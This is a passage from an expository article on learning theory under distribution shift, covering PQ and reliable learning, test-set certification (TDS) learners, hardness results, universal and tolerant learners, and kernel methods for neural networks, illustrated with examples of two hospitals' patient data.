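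Let opt₊ be the lowest false-negative rate among functions in the class that have no false positives. A *positive reliable learner* outputs a classifier with a false-positive rate of at most ε and a false-negative rate of at most opt₊ + ε. Reliable agnostic learning requires this guarantee for the class and also with the two labels swapped.

Suppose treating everyone over 50 gives the lowest error rate, 3%, but some of those errors are needless treatments. Treating only patients over 65 never treats anyone needlessly but misses 12% of patients. An agnostic learner has to come close to the 3%. A positive reliable learner only has to come close to the 12%, but it must avoid almost all needless treatments. Reliable learning is no harder than agnostic learning. Kalai and Kanade note that, in practice, one can train an ordinary classifier with a heavy penalty on false positives.

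### From reliable learning to PQ learning and back

Kalai and Kanade's PQ learner, *Slice-and-Dice*, starts with a classifier c trained on A's labels. It splits all records into those that c labels 0 and those that c labels 1, then treats each part separately. On the part that c labels 0, it repeats these steps:

1. Mix equal numbers of A's and B's records from this part. A's records keep their true labels, which are mostly 0, and B's records all get the label 1.
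2. Run the positive reliable learner on the mixture.
3. If the resulting classifier outputs 1 on less than a share ε/2 of B's records, stop. Otherwise reject the region where it outputs 1, and go back to step 1 with B's remaining records.

The true rule f has no false positives on this mixture, because it labels A's records correctly and all of B's records are labeled 1. The reliable learner must therefore output 1 on nearly as many of B's records as f does. If it outputs 1 on only a few, then f also does so on only a few, and c is right about nearly all the patients who remain. Each round rejects very few of A's patients, because the reliable learner has few false positives. There are at most (2/ε)·log(1/ε) rounds, or 46 for ε = 10%. Rejectron does a similar search but needs a full agnostic learner.

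The split matters even in the plane. Suppose A's records are all at two opposite points, u and −u, and B also has records at another opposite pair, v and −v. The labels at ±u don't determine those at ±v, so a selector should reject ±v. But every homogeneous halfspace whose boundary misses these points contains exactly one point of each pair, so none separates ±v from ±u. After the split, each part contains one point from each pair, and a halfspace can separate those two points.

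We can also turn a PQ learner into a positive reliable learner. We treat the examples with label 0 as A's data and those with label 1, without their labels, as B's. The best function with no false positives, c*, labels all of A's data correctly, so the PQ learner's guarantee applies as if c* were the true rule. The reliable learner outputs 0 where the PQ learner predicts 0, and 1 where it predicts 1 or abstains. False positives are rare because the PQ learner rejects little of A's data and, after a small adjustment, is rarely wrong about it. The false negatives are those of c*, plus the PQ learner's few errors on B's data.

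### Why simple rules become hard

A conjunction is a single AND, such as "treat if the patient has fever and vomiting". Without noise, conjunctions are easy to learn by starting with the AND of all symptoms and crossing out every symptom that some patient with label 1 lacks. But reliable learning of conjunctions is at least as hard as PAC learning DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs.

Suppose the labels follow an OR of ten ANDs, and half of the patients have label 1. None of the ten ANDs has a false positive, because a patient who satisfies any of them has label 1. Together they cover every patient with label 1, so at least one of them covers a tenth of those patients. A positive reliable learner for conjunctions must do about as well as this AND. It is right about almost all patients with label 0 and about a tenth of those with label 1, or about 55% overall. This is slightly better than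 a coin toss, but *boosting* algorithms can turn such a learner into an accurate one. They run it many times, each time giving more weight to the patients it has misclassified so far, and combine the results. The reweighting changes the distribution, so the learner must be distribution-free.

Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for PAC learning DNF formulas, a problem Valiant's 1984 paper introduced. Kalai and Kanade also cite a proof that none exists if it is hard to certify that certain random logical formulas have no solution. PQ learning of conjunctions is therefore probably hard too.

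PQ learning still appears easier than agnostic learning. For parities, the linear algebra that certified test sets can also serve as a selector, whereas cryptographers rely on the assumption that parities are hard to learn agnostically. For majority rules, which take a vote among a chosen set of yes-or-no entries, Kalai and Kanade point to the algorithm in *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (2014). That algorithm takes time 2 to a power of about √d, while every known agnostic learner takes time 2^Ω(d).

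### From a rejected test set to a rejected patient

Klivans and colleagues build a PQ learner from a TDS learner. If the TDS learner accepts B's records, the selector can accept everyone. If the TDS learner rejects them, it has distinguished m of B's records from m of A's, and a *hybrid argument* turns this into a way to distinguish a single record of B's from a single record of A's.

Suppose the TDS learner accepts 99% of test sets drawn from A but only half of those drawn from B, and each test set has m = 1,000 records. If we take a test set from A and replace its records one at a time with records from B, the probability of acceptance falls by 49 percentage points in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.049 points or more. We can put a new patient in that record's place and keep the other 999 places filled with suitable records. The TDS learner is then slightly more likely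 to accept if the patient comes from A than from B. The algorithm finds the right place and suitable records by trying many combinations and estimating the difference in acceptance probability for each.

The result is a *weak distinguisher* that uses only one record. Its advantage is of order 1/m, where the advantage is the probability that it answers "A" for a patient from A minus the probability that it answers "A" for a patient from B.

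An ordinary boosting algorithm such as AdaBoost may fail to strengthen the distinguisher. AdaBoost would reweight both populations toward the patients the distinguisher gets wrong, then run the TDS learner again. If the TDS learner rejects, the hybrid argument gives another distinguisher. If it accepts, there is no new distinguisher, so the boosting can't continue, and the classifier it outputs is accurate only on the reweighted version of B. Suppose a group makes up 60% of B's patients but only 5% of the reweighted population. A classifier with 5% error on the reweighted population can be wrong about that entire group.

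### Sorting patients into regions

Klivans and colleagues instead modify *martingale boosting*, a 2005 method of Long and Servedio. It sorts patients through a *branching program*, a network of nodes arranged in levels. At each node, the algorithm considers only the patients from A and B who reach that node, and runs the TDS learner on them:

- If very few patients from one of the hospitals reach the node, sorting stops there.
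- If the TDS learner usually accepts, sorting also stops, and the node keeps the resulting classifier.
- If the TDS learner rejects often enough, the hybrid argument gives a weak distinguisher for these patients. Those it labels "A" move one place to the right on the next level, and the others don't. Some random corrections keep the moves balanced, so that about half of an equal mixture of patients from A and B goes each way.

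A patient's path resembles a random walk with a slight drift, to the right for A's patients and to the left for B's. After T levels the drift adds up to about T/m places, while chance spreads the paths over about √T places. The drift exceeds this spread once T is much larger than m², and the algorithm uses T of order m²·log(1/ε). Paths that reach the same place merge, so level t has at most t nodes instead of the 2^t that a tree could have.

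In the simplified form of the proof, each region where sorting stops meets one of three conditions:

- *Accepted*: the TDS learner accepts B's patients in the region and outputs a classifier with error at most ε on them.
- *Mostly B*: the region's share of A's patients is at most ε times its share of B's.
- *Mostly A*: the region's share of B's patients is at most ε times its share of A's.

The selector rejects a patient only in the mostly-B regions. In an accepted region, the PQ learner uses the TDS learner's classifier for that region, and in a mostly-A region it predicts +1 for everyone. Here is an example with ε = 5% and one region of each type:

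| Region | Share of A's patients | Share of B's patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 70% | 40% | errors on at most 5% of these, or 2% of B's patients |
| Mostly B | 2% | 59% | rejects 2% of A's patients |
| Mostly A | 28% | 1% | errors on at most 1% of B's patients |

In general, the share of A's patients in mostly-B regions is at most ε times B's total share of 100%, so the selector rejects at most a share ε of A's patients. By the same calculation, at most a share ε of B's patients are in mostly-A regions, where the prediction may be wrong every time. In the accepted regions, the classifiers err on at most a share ε of the patients there. The total error at B is therefore at most 2ε. We can add the two errors because the regions divide B's actual population, whereas AdaBoost would change that population's weights.

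The full theorem gives O(ε) for both the error and the rejection rate, because the algorithm estimates the shares from samples and uses the majority vote that can make the TDS learner's error four times as large. The number of TDS learner runs is polynomial but large. With m = 1,000, ε = 5% and all constants set to 1, the network has 3 million levels and up to 4.5 trillion nodes. Classifying a new patient means running the TDS learner again at each step of the path. The path is also partly random, so the selector might accept a patient on one attempt and reject that patient on the next.

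With noise, a TDS learner with error O(λ) + ε can be turned into a PQ learner with error O(λ/η + ε) and rejection rate O(η + ε). The new algorithm also rejects any region whose share of A's patients is at most η times its share of B's. In the remaining regions, B's patients are at most about 1/η times as common as A's, so the best function's training error can be multiplied by up to 1/η at B. The earlier example with ten groups shows that an error of order λ/η is unavoidable in general.

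### Why the training distribution has to be well-behaved

Distribution-free TDS, PQ and reliable learning are now known to be equivalent up to polynomial factors. A fast distribution-free TDS learner for conjunctions would therefore give a fast PAC learner for DNF formulas.

For halfspaces, distribution-free TDS learning with error ε is at least as hard as PAC learning an intersection of on the order of 1/ε halfspaces. The points outside such an intersection form an OR of halfspaces, just as a DNF formula is an OR of ANDs. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning intersections of even two halfspaces under arbitrary distributions, and cryptographic assumptions rule one out when the number of halfspaces grows polynomially with the dimension d. Goel and colleagues report that reliable learning of halfspaces is believed to take time exponential in √d.

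Assuming a *margin* doesn't remove the difficulty. The margin of a point is its distance from the boundary divided by its distance from the origin, and halfspaces are usually easier to learn when no point has a very small margin. But a conjunction of k yes-or-no entries, coded as 1 and 0, is a halfspace that is true when the sum of these entries exceeds k − 1/2. The sum is a whole number, so it differs from this threshold by at least 1/2, and the margin shrinks only polynomially as d grows. Restricting the patients to a region adds no points near the boundary, so the reduction also works for TDS learners that require a margin.

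These results explain why the fast TDS learners for halfspaces assume a Gaussian or similar training marginal. The results are conditional, since nobody has proved that DNF formulas are hard to learn. But an efficient distribution-free TDS learner for halfspaces would be major progress on problems that have been open for decades.

The equivalence doesn't cover learners for a fixed training distribution. The reduction runs the TDS learner on A's patients in one region at a time. A Gaussian restricted to a region is no longer Gaussian, so a TDS learner designed for Gaussian data has no guarantee there. It is an open question whether PQ learning is harder in this setting. Klivans and colleagues mention constant-depth circuits as a class with an efficient TDS learner but no known efficient PQ learner, though iterative Chow filtering, from the same month, gives an efficient PQ learner for those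 circuits. For noisy halfspaces under the Gaussian distribution, the best known exponent is still larger for PQ learning than for TDS learning.

### Asking for labels of chosen records

Another way to avoid the hardness is to allow membership queries, which let the learner request the label of any point. For example, A's doctors could invent a patient's record and ask an expert whether to treat that patient. The learner must make all its queries before it receives B's records. Otherwise it could query the labels of a sample of B's patients and validate the classifier on them.

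With such queries, Klivans and colleagues get a polynomial-time PQ learner for halfspaces that works with any training distribution. Assume the halfspace is homogeneous, with unit normal w, and every record is scaled to length 1. The learner queries many random Gaussian points, multiplies each by its label and averages the results. The resulting vector points approximately along w, as in the earlier method for general halfspaces, but here the learner can use Gaussian points even if A's patients look nothing like them.

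Suppose the estimate ŵ is within γ/3 of w. The selector accepts a record x if |ŵ·x| is at least 2γ/3. Since w·x and ŵ·x differ by at most γ/3, they have the same sign for every accepted record, so the prediction is correct. The selector also accepts every record whose margin is at least γ.

But A's records might all be very close to the boundary. Suppose they are at the four points (±1, ±0.001), and the label is the sign of the second coordinate. Multiplying that coordinate by 1,000 moves the records to (±1, ±1) and raises their margin from 0.001 to 0.71, without changing any label. A *Forster transform* does this in any dimension. It applies a linear map and rescales each record to length 1, so that the average of (u·x)² is close to 1/d for every unit vector u. The labels still follow a homogeneous halfspace, with a different normal.

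After the transform, at least a 1/(4d) fraction of A's records have a margin of at least 1/(2√d), whatever the normal is. With d = 100, at least one record in 400 has a margin of 0.05 or more. If too many records lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, a suitable transform may not exist for the whole space. The algorithm then works inside a subspace that contains at least its proportional share of the records, for example at least half of them if it has half the dimensions.

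The learner sets aside the records that its selector accepts, transforms the rest and repeats. Each round labels at least 1/(4d) of the remaining records, so after 4d·log(2/ε) rounds at most ε/2 of A's records are left. A new patient from B goes through the rounds in order and gets a prediction from the first selector that accepts. If none does, the learner rejects that patient. With high probability, every accepted prediction is correct, whatever B's distribution is. The learner doesn't need B's records to build its selector.

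For d = 100, ε = 10% and δ = 1%, the stated formulas allow about 1,200 rounds, with more than a billion queries in each. The constants are surely loose, but the algorithm also has to be able to query points anywhere in space. Earlier work proved an exponential lower bound for this kind of error-free selector when the queries must stay within a bounded distance of the origin. The result is hard to apply to hospital records because a query could describe a patient aged −400, and an expert can't say how to treat such a patient.

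### Queries don't help without shift

In *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, Lange and Qiao (2025) found that queries are much less useful in testable learning, where A certifies a classifier for its own patients. If a testable learner with queries takes time t for some training distribution, an ordinary agnostic learner without queries can learn in time polynomial in t for the same distribution. So whenever agnostic learning from random examples is hard, testable learning is hard too, even with queries.

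This is surprising because queries do speed up ordinary agnostic learning for some classes. For rules that depend on only k of d yes-or-no entries, with uniform inputs, a learner with queries takes time poly(d)·2^O(k), while statistical query algorithms, which can't choose their points, need d^Ω(k).

The proof uses the testable learner to decide whether a set of labels is random or follows some function g in the class. In the simplest case, the inputs are uniform and g labels half of them 1. The proof chooses a random function r, answers every query with r's value, and gives the learner only the records whose labels match r.

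If the labels are random, each record is kept with probability 1/2 regardless of its entries. The inputs stay uniform, so the learner must accept, and its classifier is wrong about half the time on fresh records. If the labels follow g, the learner receives only records on which g and r agree. Their distribution may no longer be uniform, so the learner may reject, but if it accepts, its classifier must have low error because g fits all these records. A rejection or a low error therefore shows that the labels are not random. The queries returned only coin tosses, so the procedure doesn't require query access. An earlier result shows how to turn any method for telling random labels from structured ones into an agnostic learner.

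Klivans and colleagues call the contrast a clear separation between testable learning and TDS learning. But the two results also make different assumptions about noise. Lange and Qiao allow arbitrary labels, so the learner can't detect that the answers it gets are random. The PQ learner for halfspaces assumes that every answer follows the same halfspace as A's labels, so a simple average reveals the normal. When there is no noise, testable learning is easy even without queries.

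Lange and Qiao also leave open whether queries could speed up testable learning. Testable learning of monotone functions is far slower than agnostic learning when both use random examples. Their theorem only compares testable learning with queries to agnostic learning, so it doesn't rule out that queries help close this gap. They conjecture that queries give at most a polynomial speedup there too.

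## Does the test reject harmless shifts?

The basic definition requires a TDS learner to accept in only one case, when hospital B's marginal equals hospital A's. No two hospitals have exactly the same patients, so a learner could satisfy the definition and still reject every real test set. A needless rejection is safe, since B only loses a classifier it could have used. But the Toronto study found that many shifts do no harm.

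### How closely the moments have to agree

The moment-matching learner of Klivans and colleagues shows how strict a test can be. It rejects a test set if any moment is off by more than Δ = ε′/(M²·d^(4k)), where ε′ = ε/100 and M bounds the polynomials' coefficients. For records with 100 entries (d = 100) and quadratic polynomials (k = 2), d^(4k) is 10^16, so with ε = 10% and M = 1, the threshold is 10^(−19).

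Suppose one measurement's average is 0 at A and 0.001 standard deviations at B, and nothing else changes. The total variation distance between the two marginals is then 0.0004, so if the labeling rule stays the same, no classifier's error can rise by more than 0.04 percentage points. Yet the mismatch is 10^16 times the threshold. Even records drawn from A's own distribution would pass only if there were about 10^38 of them, because the average of m records typically differs from the true mean by about 1/√m standard deviations.

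This threshold comes from the proof, and nobody tuned it for practical use. The transfer lemma behind it uses a crude count of terms. The difference of two quadratic polynomials in 100 variables has 5,151 coefficients, each at most 2M in absolute value, so the absolute values of the coefficients of its square add up to at most (10,302·M)². With this tighter count, we can replace 10^16 with about 10^8, but the threshold is still only 10^(−11). If B loosened it to a realistic value such as 0.01, the lemma would no longer give a useful bound.

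A better constant would not be enough, because a few extreme values can change moments a lot. If one B patient in a million has an entry of 100, the entry's fourth moment rises from 3 to 103, although these patients can add at most one error per million patients. Goel and colleagues note that a moment test can reject a test marginal whose total variation distance from the training marginal is only ε/d^(O(k)). The Chow test, which also compares moments, has the same weakness.

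Tests that only check points near the classifier's boundary can accept more shifts. In the counting test for a noise-free homogeneous halfspace, doubling every entry leaves the count unchanged because it doubles each record's distance from both the boundary and the origin. Replacing 2% of the records changes the share counted by at most two percentage points.

### Universal learners

One way to avoid needless rejections is to require the learner to accept a whole family of test marginals. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call a TDS learner *universal* for a family 𝔻 if it accepts with high probability whenever B's marginal belongs to 𝔻. Soundness must still hold for every test marginal. If 𝔻 contains only the training marginal, this reduces to the basic definition. The noise-tolerant learner for homogeneous halfspaces was already universal for the family of isotropic log-concave marginals.

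For intersections of k halfspaces, with Gaussian training data, the family in their 2024 paper consists of all distributions that satisfy two conditions for every unit vector v, where C is a fixed constant:

- *Concentration*: the average of (v·x)⁴ is at most C.
- *Anti-concentration*: the density of v·x is at most C everywhere.

The first condition limits how many records lie far out in any direction, and the second limits how many crowd into a thin slab.

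These two conditions are enough because the learner uses a boundary test, which counts B's records near the boundary of the learned intersection and checks for records far from the origin. If the learned intersection has a small enough error at A, it can disagree with the true one only in those two places. The density condition limits the share of B's records within ρ of any one hyperplane to 2Cρ, so at most 2Ckρ lie that close to at least one of the k hyperplanes. The fourth-moment condition limits the share beyond r in a given direction to C/r⁴. If ρ is small and r is large, the test accepts.

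Neither condition requires B's records to look Gaussian. For example, when C = 10, Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1, meets both conditions because its fourth moment is 9 and its density is below 0.5. Its sixth moment is infinite, so a test that compares sixth moments with the Gaussian value of 15 would reject it.

A population with two clumps can also qualify. Suppose one entry is centered at −1 for half of B's patients and at +1 for the other half, with standard deviation 0.5 in each group, and the other entries are independent standard Gaussians. In every direction, the fourth moment is at most about 3.3 and the density never exceeds 0.4. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that no efficient agnostic learning algorithms are known for such heavy-tailed and multimodal distributions, even without shift.

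The density condition excludes some ordinary data. If B fills in missing measurements with the average, many records share exactly the same value, and the density has no upper limit there. The learner may still accept this test set if few of those records are near the boundary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Universality also makes training slower, because A has to locate the boundary very precisely. The table compares the universal learner with a non-universal one from the same paper. Both assume each label makes up at least a fraction ε of A's data. The numbers are for k = 2, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, with constants set to 1.

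| | Universal learner | Non-universal learner |
|---|---|---|
| Training time, apart from a polynomial in d | exp(k⁵/ε), or 10^139 | (k/ε)^(k³), or 3 × 10^10 |
| Testing time | polynomial in d, k and 1/ε | (dk)^(log 1/ε), or 200,000 |
| Joint error λ it can tolerate | exp(−k/ε), or 2 × 10^(−9) | (k/ε)^(−k), or 1 in 400 |

The universal learner is therefore limited in practice to noise-free labels. The Chow test can tolerate a joint error of order ε, but it takes much longer to run.

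For convex sets that depend on k directions, the fourth-moment condition stays the same, but the density condition now covers every subspace of up to k dimensions and caps the density there at C^(k²). This cap keeps any cell in the earlier grid test from holding too many records. The universal version takes exponentially longer to train than the basic grid-based learner. Its testing time, apart from a polynomial in d, rises from (k/ε)^(O(k)) to k^(O(k³/ε²)). For k = 3 and ε = 0.1, again with constants set to 1, that is an increase from 27,000 to about 10^1288.

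### Tolerant learners

A *tolerant* TDS learner must accept with high probability whenever the total variation distance between the two marginals is at most a chosen tolerance θ. Goel and colleagues gave the first efficient learners of this kind in 2024.

The certified error then has to depend on θ. Suppose A's data are Gaussian and all of A's labels are −1. B's patients follow the same distribution, except that 2% of them all have the same record, 30 units from the origin. The true halfspace's boundary might be 20 units out in the direction of that record, or far beyond it. A's data look the same in both cases, and a learner with θ = 2% has to accept in both. Whichever label it gives that record is wrong in one of them, so for general halfspaces no tolerant learner can certify an error below θ.

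Raising the cutoff in the earlier construction turns any PQ learner into a tolerant learner. When the marginals are within θ of each other, a selector with rejection rate η rejects at most η + θ of B's patients, so the tolerant learner rejects the test set only if the selector rejects noticeably more than that. The certified error is γ + η + θ + ε, where γ is the PQ learner's error bound. With γ = η = ε = 1% and θ = 2%, this error is 5%. For noise-free general halfspaces, the running time is still d^(O(log 1/ε)).

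This route works poorly with noisy labels, because PQ learners can multiply the joint error by 1/η. Goel and colleagues instead apply their outlier-removal procedure directly. It removes only regions at least R times as common at B as at A.

A small distance between the marginals cannot cause many removals. Let b be the share of B's patients that the procedure removes, and let a be the share of A's patients in the same regions. Apart from small sampling errors:

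1. Each removal takes at least R times as large a share from B as from A, so a ≤ b/R.
2. The removed regions together form one event, so b − a ≤ θ.
3. Hence b ≤ θ/(1 − 1/R), which is 1.11θ for R = 10.

The learner can therefore reject the test set if the procedure removes much more than this, and otherwise use its classifier for all of B's patients. The theorem certifies an error of

O(λ) + 2θ + ε.

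The 2θ term allows for errors on removed patients. A PQ learner needs R to be about 1/η to protect A's patients from rejection, but a constant R is enough here, so the bound doesn't divide λ by η. The exponent of d for halfspaces also stays at about 1/ε², as in the basic moment-matching learner, instead of rising to 1/ε⁴.

The tolerant learner can accept marginals that are far apart as long as its error bound holds, so it avoids the exponential resources needed to test total variation distance itself. It must accept if no kind of patient is more than twice as common at B as at A, because no region then meets the condition for removal. For example, if 20% of patients at A and 40% at B are over 70, and the distribution within each age group is the same at both, the distance is 0.2 but the learner still accepts.

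In *Iterative Chow Filtering* (2026), Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed that L1 sandwiching polynomials are enough for tolerant learning too. Putting their PQ bound into the construction above gives a certified error of

λ_test + (λ_train + opt_train)/η + η + θ + ε.

If the best function errs on 1% of patients at each hospital and θ = 2%, the best choice of η is about 14%, and the bound is 31% + ε. The paper reports that a direct analysis of the filter gives sharper bounds for the tolerant setting.

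With a fixed R, the filter's transfer lemma limits the error on the remaining patients to λ_test + R·(λ_train + opt_train) + ε. The removal argument also applies to this filter, so the removed patients add at most θ/(1 − 1/R). For R = 2, the total in the same example is 1% + 4% + 4% = 9%, plus ε. As θ approaches 0, R can approach 1, and the bound approaches λ + opt_train + ε, which is what the Chow test certifies without tolerance.

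### A rescaled Gaussian and a contaminated one

Two examples show that universal and tolerant learners cover different shifts. In both, each record has 100 entries, A's data are standard Gaussian, and the labels have no noise.

In the first example, every entry at B has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, perhaps because B's instruments use a slightly different scale. This is harmless for a homogeneous halfspace, since multiplying a record by a positive number never changes its label. The error is therefore the same at B as at A. But the total variation distance is about 0.5, because small differences add up over a hundred entries. For a single entry it would be only 0.05.

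In the second example, 98% of B's records follow A's distribution, and each of the other 2% has one entry of 30 or −30, perhaps because someone typed it in the wrong unit. The distance is 0.02, so the shift can raise the error by at most two percentage points.

| | Entries rescaled by 1.1 | 2% of records at ±30 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Second moment of an affected entry | 1.21 | 19 |
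| Largest fourth moment in any direction | 4.4 | about 16,000 |
| Moment-matching test | rejects | rejects |
| Universal learner, C = 10 | must accept | may reject |
| Tolerant learner, θ = 2% | may reject | must accept |

In the second example, the tolerant learner certifies an error of 4% + ε. With R = 10, the removal procedure removes 2.2% of B's records, as in the earlier calculation with the same outliers. This is almost exactly the limit of 1.11θ.

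"May reject" means only that no theorem guarantees acceptance. In the rescaled example, every quadratic polynomial whose average square at A is 1 has an average square of at most about 4.3 at B. Goel and colleagues' procedure stops when this value is at most 50, so it would remove nothing. Higher-degree polynomials magnify the rescaling more, so this calculation doesn't apply to the degrees needed for halfspaces when ε is small.

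If both changes happen at once, neither guarantee applies, because the fourth moment is too large for the universal learner and the distance is too large for the tolerant one. Goel and colleagues leave open whether one learner can accept every test marginal that is close to some member of a broad family. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noted in 2026 that some TDS learners for special classes still had no tolerant version.

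## Are there certificates for neural networks?

The learners discussed so far all answer yes or no, but a neural network usually outputs a number, such as a patient's expected stay in days. In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025), Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave what they describe as the first provably efficient algorithms for learning neural networks under distribution shift.

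Each neuron in a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function called the *activation*, and passes the result to the next layer. Two common activations are the *sigmoid*, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the *ReLU*, max(0, z). The depth t is the number of layers of weights, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2.

Both activations are *1-Lipschitz*, which means that the output never changes by more than the input does. A network with moderate weights therefore gives similar outputs for nearby records. A halfspace's label flips at the boundary, so the earlier proofs had to limit how many records lie near it. Networks don't need that limit, and the training marginal only has to avoid extreme values.

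### A different error and a different benchmark

For numerical predictions, the paper measures error by the root-mean-square difference between prediction and label:

err(h; D) = √( E_D[(y − h(x))²] ).

With error measured this way, λ is still the joint error, and opt is the smallest error at hospital A of any network in the class. Completeness is the same as before. Soundness now requires that if the learner accepts, then with high probability

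err(h; test) ≤ λ + opt + ε.

If some network is off by one day at each hospital, λ is at most 2 and opt is at most 1, so the certified error is at most three days plus ε. Measured as mean squared error, which many programs report, that is nine times the best network's error. The bound is still better than the 32λ that Klivans and colleagues proved using moment matching for classifiers. They had to convert a squared distance into a rate of mistakes, whereas here the error is a distance and obeys the triangle inequality.

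### Rare patients with large values

In classification, patients who make up one millionth of B's population can add at most one millionth to the error. Regression has no such limit, because a single prediction can be wrong by any amount.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues turn this into an impossibility proof. Suppose the class is the linear functions w·x with ‖w‖ at most 1, and all of A's records and labels are 0. At B, one patient in a million has a record 1,000 units from the origin, in some direction w. That patient's label could be 1,000, as w·x predicts, or 0, as the zero function predicts. Either way, some function in the class makes no errors at either hospital, so λ and opt are both 0.

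A sample of 10,000 records from B contains such a patient only about 1% of the time, so the learner must nearly always accept. Whatever it predicts for the distant record, it is off by at least 500 in one of the two worlds, and its mean squared error there is at least 500²/1,000,000 = 0.25. A larger sample would not help, because the same argument works with a rarer, more distant patient.

The average squared label in this example never exceeds 1, so a limit on that average is not enough. The main theorems assume that all labels at both hospitals lie between −M and M, and the learner cuts off its predictions at the same values. A limit on a higher moment also works. For instance, if the average of y⁴ is at most Y, cutting off the labels at M = √Y/ε changes the root-mean-square error by at most ε.

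The paper's abstract says the paper makes no assumptions about the test distribution. That is true of B's inputs, but the paper has to assume something about B's labels, and this assumption cannot be checked. It is often harmless, since a risk always lies between 0 and 1.

### Features built from both hospitals' records

The first of the paper's two algorithms uses a *kernel*, a formula K(x, z) that compares two records and equals the inner product of two long lists of features computed from them. The *multinomial kernel* of degree ℓ is

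K(x, z) = 1 + x·z + (x·z)² + … + (x·z)^ℓ.

The features of the kernel K are all the products of at most ℓ coordinates. If x has 100 entries and ℓ = 10, there are about 10^20 of them (counting different orders separately), but computing K(x, z) takes only one inner product and a few powers. A weighted sum of terms K(x, z), for fixed records z, is a polynomial in x of degree at most ℓ, so we can fit polynomials without listing their monomials.

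Comparing the averages of 10^20 products at the two hospitals is out of the question, so the algorithm compares far fewer features:

1. Draw m labeled records from A and m unlabeled records from B. These are the reference records. Describe every other record x by 2m features, K(x, z) for each reference record z.
2. Fit A's labels by least squares with a weighted sum of the m features that come from A's reference records, subject to a limit on the sum's norm in the kernel's feature space. Call the result p̂.
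3. Draw N fresh records from each hospital. Among all weighted sums of the 2m features, find the one whose average square at B is largest compared with its average square at A.
4. Reject if this ratio exceeds 1 + ε²/(50G), or if any record from B lies more than R from the origin. Otherwise output p̂, cut off at −M and M.

Here R is the radius of a ball that contains all of A's records, and G is the largest squared value that any function within the norm limit can take in that ball.

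Step 3 is a standard eigenvalue problem. For each hospital, the computer builds a 2m × 2m matrix with the average product of every pair of features. It then checks that every combination of features that is always 0 at A is also always 0 at B, before finding the largest ratio. The records have to be fresh because the features depend on the reference records.

A small example with K(x, z) = x·z and R = 2 shows why some of the features must come from B's records. A's records are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), B's are the four points (±1, ±1), and the correct label is x₁ + x₂. The second entry is always 0 at A, so p̂ = x₁ fits perfectly there, but it is off by 1 for every patient at B. A's reference records produce only the features x₁ and −x₁, whose average square is 1 at both hospitals, so a test that used only these would accept. B's reference records (1, 1) and (1, −1) add the features x₁ + x₂ and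 x₁ − x₂. Their difference is 2x₂, whose average square is 0 at A and 4 at B, so the algorithm rejects.

### Why passing the test bounds the error

Let f* be the network that achieves λ, with errors λ_train at A and λ_test at B. Distances between functions are again root-mean-square differences. The proof assumes that for every network in the class, some function that satisfies the norm limit stays within ε of it throughout the ball.

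1. By the triangle inequality, the output's error at B is at most λ_test plus the distance between the output and f* at B.
2. The *representer theorem*, a standard result about kernels, gives a weighted sum p* of the 2m features that is within ε of f* on the combined reference records. On either hospital's half alone, the distance is then at most √2·ε, which the proof rounds up to 1.5ε.
3. The difference p̂ − p* is also a weighted sum of the 2m features. Nobody knows p*, but the test covers every such sum, so the average square of p̂ − p* at B is at most 1 + ε²/(50G) times its value at A. That value is at most 4G, so the average square grows by at most 0.08ε² and the distance by at most 0.3ε.
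4. At A, the distance between p̂ and p* is at most the sum of their errors. The error of p̂ is at most opt + ε, because the functions that step 2 of the algorithm searches include one that fits about as well as the best network. The error of p* is at most λ_train + 1.5ε.

The total is λ_test + λ_train + opt + 4.3ε. Sampling errors bring the last term to 5ε, so the learner starts with an ε five times smaller. Because p* depends on B's reference records, the proof controls the sampling errors with a bound that holds for all functions within the norm limit at once. For kernels, this bound doesn't depend on the number of features.

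Completeness needs one more condition. Suppose some combination of features is 0 for all but a few extremely rare patients. Of two fresh samples from A, one may contain such a patient and the other none, and the ratio in step 3 is then infinite without any shift. *Hypercontractivity* rules this out. It requires that for every polynomial p of degree ℓ and every whole number s,

E[p(x)^(2s)] ≤ (Cs)^(2ℓs) · (E[p(x)²])^s.

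For a polynomial that equals 1 for a share q of patients and 0 for the rest, setting s = 2 gives q ≥ (2C)^(−4ℓ). So if a yes-or-no entry is "yes" for one patient in 10,000, C must be at least 5. The running time contains a factor of C^ℓ, so rare entries make the learner slow. Log-concave distributions and the uniform distribution over ±1 entries are hypercontractive with a constant C. The soundness proof doesn't use hypercontractivity, so if A's data aren't hypercontractive, the learner may reject unnecessarily, but the guarantee for an acceptance still holds.

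Unlike the moment tests for classifiers, this algorithm compares one sample with another, so A doesn't have to know its training marginal. But the comparison is extremely strict. For linear functions with ‖w‖ at most 1 and records in the unit ball, G = 1. With ε = 0.1, the learner rejects if the average squared component in any direction is more than 0.02% larger at B than at A. Measuring differences that small takes on the order of 10^12 fresh records, even if we set the constants to 1 and leave out the factor for the failure probability. The learner also rejects if a single mistyped entry puts one of those records outside the ball.

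### The fully polynomial case

The running time depends mostly on the degree of polynomial a network requires, because G grows exponentially with the degree. Sigmoids need low degrees. For z between −1 and 1, the cubic 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48 is always within 0.002 of the sigmoid. The ReLU has a corner at 0, and the best cubic on the same interval has a maximum error of 0.0625. Halving the error adds a few degrees for the sigmoid but roughly doubles the degree for the ReLU. To reach error ε, the sigmoid therefore needs a degree of order log(1/ε) and a running time polynomial in 1/ε, while the ReLU needs a degree of order 1/ε and a running time of 2^O(1/ε).

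The algorithm is fully polynomial, meaning polynomial in all the quantities that may grow, for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoids under these conditions:

- A's records lie in a ball of constant radius, and their distribution is hypercontractive with a constant C.
- The weights into each hidden neuron form a vector of at most constant length.
- The absolute values of the output weights add up to at most W.
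- The labels at both hospitals lie between −M and M.

The running time and the number of records are then polynomial in d, 1/ε, W and M, for a fixed failure probability. The number of hidden neurons affects them only through W.

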